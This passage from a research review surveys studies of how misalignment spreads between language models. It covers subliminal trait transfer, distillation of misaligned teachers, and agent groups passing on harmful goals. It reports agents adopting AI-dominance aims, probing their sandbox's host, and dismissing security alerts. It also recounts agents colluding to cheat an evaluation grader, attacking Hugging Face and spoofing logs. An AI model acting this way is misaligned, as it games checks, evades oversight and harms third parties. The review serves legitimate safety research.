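| Tool use, rewritten answers | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics, original answers | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics, rewritten answers | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |

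With rewritten answers, the model learned the new task at least as well and mostly kept its other abilities. But it lost some of its safety training, as mathematics data still lowered the rate of safe responses under attack from 88.9% to 65.6%. GPT-4 judged the results in the last column, which may partly reflect a preference for chattier answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of original and rewritten answers. The larger the share of rewritten answers, the less the weights changed and the less the model forgot. This fits the account above, although the rewritten answers are not strictly on-policy, because the model wrote them with the reference answer in its context, whereas in training it is given only the question.

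Ren, Wu and Liu tested familiarity more directly in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024). They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 1,000 training questions and paraphrase the answers, then sorted the versions into two sets, one with low perplexity and one with high perplexity under the model to be trained. Mistral-7B solved 30.3% of algebra problems after training on GPT-4's low-perplexity answers and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity ones. Training on the low-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in one.

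The paraphrases may also have been worse answers, since paraphrasing can make text clumsy or introduce errors as well as make it less familiar. The results for Claude's low-perplexity sets are identical to those for its original answers, so the comparison seems to be between originals and paraphrases.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 correct the answers of Mistral and Llama 2 13B with as few changes as possible, then trained each model on each set separately. This gives a grid of two authors and two readers, like those in the persuasion studies. The figures below are our averages of the reported accuracy over five tasks.

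| Model being trained | Mistral's corrected answers | Llama's corrected answers | GPT-4's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 46.8% | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Llama | 32.2% | 33.2% | 31.8% |

Mistral's own corrected answers were the most predictable to it, with a perplexity of 2.5, compared with 3.5 for Llama's and 3.8 for GPT-4's. Yet it learned equally well from all three. The interaction between author and reader is 0.9 points, which means a model's own text has an average advantage of less than half a point. Ren and colleagues conclude that models are familiar with the output of language models in general, which they partly attribute to overlapping training data.

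A model's own text can also be worse training data than human text. After training on its own correct answers to common-sense questions, Mistral scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on human explanations. The researchers found that many of Mistral's answers had reached the right choice through unsound reasoning.

### Training on the student's own words

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote, but it can also write the text itself while the teacher only scores it. This is called on-policy distillation, and its loss for a text of N tokens is

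L = Σᵢ [ln p_student(wᵢ) − ln p_teacher(wᵢ)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.25, the token adds 0.69 to the loss, and training makes the student less likely to write it there. If the teacher gave it 0.8 instead, the token subtracts 0.47 from the loss, and the student becomes more likely to write it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that this method can transfer misalignment, although we might expect it to change the student's existing behaviour little because the student trains only on its own words. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful answers from one narrow area, such as medical advice, to produce a misaligned teacher. The student started from the original, aligned version of the same model and trained on either harmless requests covering 29 subjects or mathematics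 problems. For the harmless requests, they filtered misaligned answers out of the teacher's text.

The table shows how often the student gave misaligned but coherent answers afterwards, averaged over four teachers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | Harmless requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitates the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
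| Student matches all the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student writes, teacher scores | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than ordinary imitation on the harmless requests and about the same amount on mathematics. Differences of a few percentage points may be noise, because another table in the paper gives 28.0% for what appears to be the same condition as the 31.8% result. Filtering misaligned answers out of the student's own text, which removed 15% to 20% of it, did not reduce the transfer.

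These results can be reconciled with those of Yang and colleagues, whose model kept more of its safety training when it learned from its own words, because the training targets differ. Their model was trained to reproduce the words, whereas on-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so the student can write entirely familiar text and still learn to write differently. When Askin and colleagues trained the student to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions to the mathematics problems, which neither model had written, the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

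Conversely, an aligned teacher returned misaligned students almost to the original model's level with any of the three methods. Askin and colleagues suggest that this worked more completely because the models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Answers to harmless requests can contain slightly bad advice that a filter may miss, but Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that even lists of numbers can carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's main experiment. A teacher model was told to love owls and wrote number sequences, and a student fine-tuned on those sequences also came to prefer owls. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, but mostly only when the teacher and student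 had the same starting weights.

Blank and colleagues studied a teacher and student that are the same model with different prompts. The teacher's system prompt contains a line such as "You love cats", and the student trains without that prompt on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed direction added to the network's activity, and that training installs a similar direction in the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote, almost none of the trait transferred. When they undid the student's change along the direction it had learned, more than half of the trait disappeared.

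Number sequences can transfer a model's direction for a trait because adding that direction slightly changes which numbers the model writes. In another network, the same trait corresponds to a different direction, which affects the numbers differently. To test this, the team added each model's direction for a trait while the model read number sequences. This made the model's own sequences easier to predict, but adding OLMo's directions made Qwen's sequences harder for OLMo to predict. With two versions of OLMo-3 that had different later training, adding the directions did make each other's text easier to predict, so the transfer may also work between closely related models.

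For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, the directions did not change the untrained model's preferences, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. The effect appeared with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when the team trained all the weights.

Small changes to the data can destroy the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that *Subliminal Learning* found this when the numbers in each response were shuffled. The 2026 paper also cites a study in which paraphrasing removed the effect, while Askin and colleagues cite two in which traits passed through paraphrased text. These results may be compatible if the studies paraphrased in different ways, because a paraphrase by someone else replaces the teacher's choice of tokens, while a paraphrase by the teacher introduces it.

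### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ_T that improves it on some task. The student then takes one step to bring its output on an unrelated input closer to the teacher's. If the matrix J describes how that output responds to small changes in the weights, the teacher's output has changed by about JΔ_T. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the student's step Δ_S is ηJᵀJΔ_T, so

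Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The student's step never has a component opposite to the teacher's. If the teacher's step changed its output on the training input, the student's step also makes the student slightly better at the teacher's task, whatever that input was.

For example, take a model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The teacher's training raises a to 0.10 and leaves b unchanged. On an unrelated input, the output is 2a + b, so the teacher's output is 0.20 and the student's is 0. Training the student on the teacher's output with a step size of 0.1 raises a by 0.04 and b by 0.02. This reproduces part of the teacher's change to a, but also changes b, which the teacher's training did not. If the student had started with a at 0.3, its output would have been 0.60, and training would have lowered a, the opposite of the teacher's change.

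The theorem assumes identical starting weights and one small gradient step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only near the starting weights. As the teacher moves further from them, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small image classifier, with a set-up from *Subliminal Learning*. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to read handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student learns to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student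 never trained on a digit, it classified an average of 55% of test images correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

In 78% of steps, the student's update pointed partly in the direction that improves digit reading. The overlap was tiny, averaging a cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). But when the researchers removed this component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. A training method designed to block subliminal learning reduced accuracy only to 49%.

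The theorem gives the direction of the student's step but not its size, and in language models that step may be too weak to matter. Blank and colleagues found that the trait did not transfer with plain gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each update. It did transfer with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the update for each weight.

### How much data misalignment needs

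In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) tested how much data it takes for one model to pass a bad trait to another. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements, and another to correct them. They then fine-tuned copies of the second model on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences written by the first. With about 250 sequences, the rate of agreement with false statements jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and it stayed near that level with more data. Copies trained on the original GPT-2's sequences did not deteriorate in the same way on broader tests of behaviour.

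The threshold of 250 is unlikely to carry over to larger models. Vir and Bhatnagar tested no amounts between 100 and 250, and they used a small model to score answers by their similarity to reference texts. The amount of training also mattered for Blank and colleagues' larger models. Qwen learned to prefer peacocks after ten passes through the data, but not after two.

A model can also pass on misalignment through what it writes about itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular opinions about art, which made it broadly misaligned. They asked this version questions about itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 on its answers. The newly trained model was slightly more misaligned on average than the model that wrote the answers. It was more misaligned in tests of whether a model would disable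 monitoring or frame a colleague, and somewhat less in open-ended conversation. Training on the original model's answers about itself had no such effect.

Tagade and colleagues suggest that misalignment might spread through groups of agents in this way. But they tested one model on one dataset, and the misalignment may have been more explicit in the answers than it could be in number sequences. They also didn't train a different model on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a shared starting point was necessary.

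The same study found that after fine-tuning on harmful data, models usually could no longer recognise their own summaries better than chance. Training models to recognise their own summaries beforehand made them more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning, and did so more consistently than other harmless training. When used afterwards to undo the damage in GPT-4.1, it worked no better than training on general knowledge questions or correct advice.

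### How training could affect reading

Subliminal learning depends on shared weights because models with the same weights change in similar ways during training. Reading a message doesn't change the weights, so this mechanism can't make the message more persuasive to a copy. Whether hidden signals can also work through a prompt is a separate question. Low-perplexity text, which a model predicts well, tends to change the model less in ordinary fine-tuning, so the ease of learning from it isn't evidence that a copy will believe or obey it.

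The two could occur together if a developer trains a model on text its own instances wrote. Suppose the company in the coding example fine-tunes the same model on its agents' saved conversations. It first deletes every conversation that mentions switching off the security check, but keeps the routine code written by the agent whose unusual system prompt led to the plan. That code might still carry traces of the prompt, just as the number sequences carried a preference for cats. Such traces pass most easily when the new model starts from the same weights as the agent that wrote the code, as it does here.

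If they did pass, every instance would pick up some of the first agent's inclination. The others might then find its plan less surprising and accept it more quickly. No experiment described here has tested this sequence. The students also trained only on data from the altered teacher, or with that teacher scoring their answers, so it is unclear how much would pass if one agent in a thousand had the harmful prompt.

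Deleting openly harmful text would not be a reliable safeguard. Askin and colleagues cite work on models that learned to cheat during production training, where filtering out the cheating episodes did not remove the later misalignment. A developer could instead record which prompt and model version produced each conversation, and discard all the work of any instance found to have had harmful instructions. Training a model with different starting weights on the conversations should block most of the hidden traces, but that model would still learn from any harmful advice the filter had missed.

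## What happens when instances pass harmful goals to each other

An agent can pick up a goal from another agent's message, without training on that agent's text, then start working towards it and pass it on. Several research teams tested this in 2026 with groups of agents that shared a model. The harmful text mostly reached agents as messages from other instances. The results show how far a harmful goal can spread between copies, but not whether it would spread less far between different models.

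### Teams of six coding agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead the agents holding them to spread them. They put six coding agents to work on a shared project in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents took tasks from a queue, could message one another directly, and had 30 turns each. One of the six had a different system prompt, which gave it a cause and urged it to win the others over. It could only send messages.

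Two of the causes, protecting whales and AI welfare, were mostly benign. The other two were global dominance by one country (China, Germany or the United States) and AI dominance over people.

Each ordinary agent kept a private memory file, which the researchers used to decide whether it had adopted the cause. At the end of the session, the system warned these agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them one more turn to write down what mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. The researchers also tried judging whole transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods too noisy.

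The scoring rules differed between causes. For whales, an agent that only retold a story scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause independently, for instance by proposing specific protections. For AI dominance, writing instructions that told other agents to resist human control was enough to score 3. The standard for this harmful cause was, if anything, lower, so strict scoring doesn't explain why it spread less.

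The AI welfare goal spread in every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which did not write it to memory, apparently because it handled the task poorly. The AI dominance goal spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, tried and failed to adapt the harmful prompts to Haiku, then adapted them to Gemini. GPT-5.4 was tested only with prompts made for another model, so its result is weaker evidence of resistance than Haiku's.

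Gemini agents that adopted AI dominance as a goal dropped their assigned work and wrote manifestos and code meant to help the goal persist. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in 1 of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud system that hosted its sandbox. The agents also often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not adopted the goal, even when both agents in the conversation had started with ordinary instructions. Those teammates ran on the same model, so the agents seem to have been loyal to the goal rather than to copies of their own model.

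In a second arrangement, the first agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach the rest. Adoption was low because the cause usually did not spread past that teammate. The teammate had ordinary instructions, while the first agent had a strange system prompt. The teammate's messages should therefore have been more familiar to the remaining agents than the first agent's, but this evidently did not make up for the extra step.

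### Passing a request from pair to pair

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues connected agents in pairs for ten turns each and then erased their contexts, leaving only their files. They then paired every agent that had adopted the message with a new agent. In one set of experiments, the messages asked agents to take an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting files, and to pass the request on.

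Agents could store the request either in a file that the system inserts into their system prompt or in an ordinary file. The table shows what happened at the next meeting. The last column excludes meetings in which the carrier never passed on the request.

| Carrier | Recipient adopted the request | Carrier did not pass it on | Recipient rejected it | Success when the carrier tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
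| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| Later agent, request in its system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Later agent, request in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

Later agents were about as persuasive as the first one when they tried, but they often did not try. Many became distracted by leftover work or ignored a note that was not in their system prompt. A request in the system prompt also works like the continuation framing described earlier, because it presents the behaviour as something the agent already does.

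About 88% of the later carriers had the request in their system prompt, so the average chance of transmission was about 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17%, or 50%. A request tends to spread when each carrier passes it to more than one agent on average, which at 50% means meeting more than about two agents. Near that threshold, even a small same-model effect would matter. Suppose each carrier meets two agents, and the chance of transmission is 48% between different models and 52% between copies (invented values). Over ten rounds, the expected number of new carriers per round would fall by a third among different models and grow by almost half among copies.

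Agents tended to restate ideologies in their own words, unlike requests for an action. A message about AI supremacy turned into one about maintaining a framework until humans decided what it was for. A message about AI welfare lost its claims about rights and kept only a promise to treat the next agent's mind as real. These milder versions spread just as well as the originals. The ideologies that kept their content for many steps were mostly ones that agents copied word for word.

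The same-model effect should be strongest for text that a copy has put in its own words, but in these chains, restating the message tended to remove its harmful part. The inclinations that copies share can therefore filter out harmful goals, at least in models whose inclinations are good.

A model's resistance in one setting did not reliably predict its resistance in another. GPT-5.4, which had not adopted the goal of AI dominance in the team experiment, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the requests for actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these requests even when the researchers had put them in its own system prompt, and warned the other agent instead.

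The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the recipient's system prompt. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and told the recipient not to comply with any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, the requests for actions almost completely stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 new versions of the requests against Haiku with the warning in place, and none spread beyond one step. Some protected agents persuaded the carrier to delete the request from its files.

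The warning probably works so well because these requests must include an explicit instruction to pass them on. A plan to switch off a security check contains no such instruction, so the warning might not help the second coding agent. The tests of the warning also covered only pairs, not the six-agent team, where several teammates can press the same point repeatedly.

They also looked for such messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts written to spread from agent to agent, but almost no sign that agents passed them on. In the clearest case, other agents stopped posting soon after seven coordinated accounts stopped. Moltbook's agents presumably run on various models, so they are the closest thing in the study to a mixed population. However, the low spread on Moltbook is not evidence that different models distrust each other, because agents in the pair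 experiments were also more suspicious when told they were on a social network.

### A bias carried by a number

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether something like subliminal learning can happen through messages, without any training. They arranged six instances of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain, where each agent wrote to the next. They instructed the first agent to love a particular three-digit number and to share that love, and gave the other agents ordinary instructions.

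Models associate some numbers with unrelated ideas. For example, an instance of Qwen told to favour 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. After the agents had talked to each other, the researchers gave each one the messages it had sent or received and asked it for its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal by name.

Talking about any number can change an agent's answers, so the team compared the linked numbers with random ones. On average, the numbers linked to lions led the first agent to name the lion 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio fell to about 6 for the second agent and 2 for the sixth. With the strongest linked numbers, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth.

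The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the team compared numbers that made Qwen more accurate on 684 questions about common misconceptions with numbers that made it less accurate. The third agent answered 74.2% of the questions correctly after conversations about the accuracy-raising numbers and 73.8% after conversations about the accuracy-lowering ones. Qwen scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy by more than four points.

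This mechanism gives a reason to expect influence between copies of one model to differ from influence between different models. Weckbecker and colleagues explain that the links between numbers and ideas are particular to each model, so an agent on a different model might also start to love 613 without becoming fonder of lions. They did not test this with a chain that mixed models. Even if they are right, the mechanism doesn't require copies to trust each other, since the receiving agent never sees a claim about lions that it could believe or reject.

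### Competitive games and security alerts

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, researchers at IBM had three agents play games in which each player could cooperate or betray the others. Before and after five rounds, a player with ordinary instructions answered yes-or-no questions about its character, and its trait score was the share of answers that matched a given trait. In the first setting, all three players had the same ordinary instructions. In the second setting, the instructions encouraged one opponent to cooperate and the other to lie and win by any means.

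Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) rose by 0.06 after games between ordinary players and by 0.36 after games that included a malicious player. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 0.14 and 0.25, respectively. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell in both settings, and the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b barely changed. DeepSeek's score rose even without a malicious player, so competition alone can have this effect, and not all of the change is contagion.

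The questionnaire also asked whether the model would want to cooperate with copies of itself. After games with the malicious player, agreement rose by 0.05 to 0.10 in three of the models and fell by 0.11 in Llama. Qwen became more willing to cooperate with copies and less willing to cooperate with AI systems that had opposing goals. These are only stated preferences, and the players' instructions did not identify the model their opponents ran on.

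*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task closer to the example of the two coding agents. Twelve instances of Llama 3.1 8B monitored a computer system and decided whether to pass an alert to a person or dismiss it. They met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings, and their instructions rewarded them for matching their partner's choice. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

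The researchers then predicted how often the honest agents would dismiss the alert under attack. If honest agents do so with probability m, and k of the 12 agents are adversaries, the chance that a partner dismisses it is roughly

φ = [(12 − k)m + k] / 12

With four adversaries and m = 0.65, φ is (8 × 0.65 + 4)/12, or 0.77. Magistrali and Shani knew from rounds without adversaries how often agents dismissed the alert after remembering zero to five dismissals by their partners. They averaged these rates, weighting each by the probability of remembering that many dismissals when partners dismiss with probability φ. The forecast is the value of m at which this average equals m.

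| Adversaries | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecast doesn't need a separate term for trust between copies. But all the honest agents ran on the same model, so the rates measured before the attack would already include any extra weight that agents give to copies. Researchers could look for this effect by replacing half of the honest agents with a different model and comparing how strongly an agent responds to dismissals from each kind of partner.

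Honest copies sometimes helped each other resist. In one scenario, adversaries raised the honest agents' dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when agents remembered only their partners' choices. When they also remembered an honest partner's one-sentence reason, the attack had almost no effect. In other tests, seeing reasons did not reliably protect the group. Average behaviour returned towards its original level after the researchers removed or replaced the adversaries.

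The four sets of experiments differ in who wrote the harmful text, but none of their main results comes from a group that mixed models.

| Experiment | Model running the group | Author of the harmful or biasing text | Mixed-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | One of several models per team or chain | Copy with a special system prompt | None; the models differed only between groups |
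| Weckbecker and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, with some tests on Llama 3.1 8B | Copy told to love a number | None |
| *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion* | Apparently one of four models per game | Copy told to win by any means | None; the "mixed" games mixed personas |
| Magistrali and Shani | Llama 3.1 8B | The researchers, as a fixed script | None |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation worked together and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No researcher had planted the idea. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

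According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days working together to get the grading program to accept their cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents launched the attack mainly to learn how this program worked.

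The evidence on how agents judged each other's messages is mixed. Soffer and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation, report that agents shared an identity as "the collective" and faced strong pressure to follow the group's norms, which extended to agents sacrificing themselves for it. But at least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's behaviour was malicious. About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, though some may not have seen the plan.

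The logs are also an imperfect record. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An agent may also have written approvingly about the group to keep the group's cooperation.

### Trust in copies or a shared goal

The agents in the incident may have followed each other's messages for reasons other than trust in copies of themselves. They were all taking the same evaluation and had the same reason to find out how its grader worked. A method for getting a better score is useful whoever sends it, and the reader can often check that it works. Many of the agents might also have cheated without any messages because they shared the same inclinations.

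The group's identity could have had its own effect. Even a colour label can increase conformity, so the name "the swarm" might have had the same effect on agents running on different models.

The incident provides evidence on at most one cell of the author-reader grid used for persuasion, the influence of a model's messages on its own copies. Even that evidence is uncertain, because there was no comparable group without a message board, so we can't tell how many agents would have joined the attack on their own.

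Potter and colleagues (2026) study peer-preservation, in which a model acts to keep another AI system from being shut down. An agent could protect a peer this way and still doubt what the peer says.

The incident also differs from the *Mind Viruses* experiments in how the harmful idea related to the agents' assigned work. In the experiments, the idea of AI dominance competed with that work, and having a task reduced the spread of harmful requests in the chains of pairs. In the Hugging Face case, the harmful plan was a way to do well on the task, so focusing on the task offered no protection. The plan to switch off the security check would similarly help both coding agents meet their deadline, and two different models under the same pressure might also agree to it.

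The logs could still support a controlled test. In a sealed sandbox, researchers could give an instance of the original model the evaluation task and selected messages from the board, with the technical details replaced by harmless equivalents. They could do the same with instances of other models, and run each model without messages as a baseline. They could then repeat the test with messages that one of the other models wrote under the same conditions. If the original model's messages raised cooperation by the same amount in every model, after allowing for how easily each model is influenced, researchers would not need to assume a special trust between copies.
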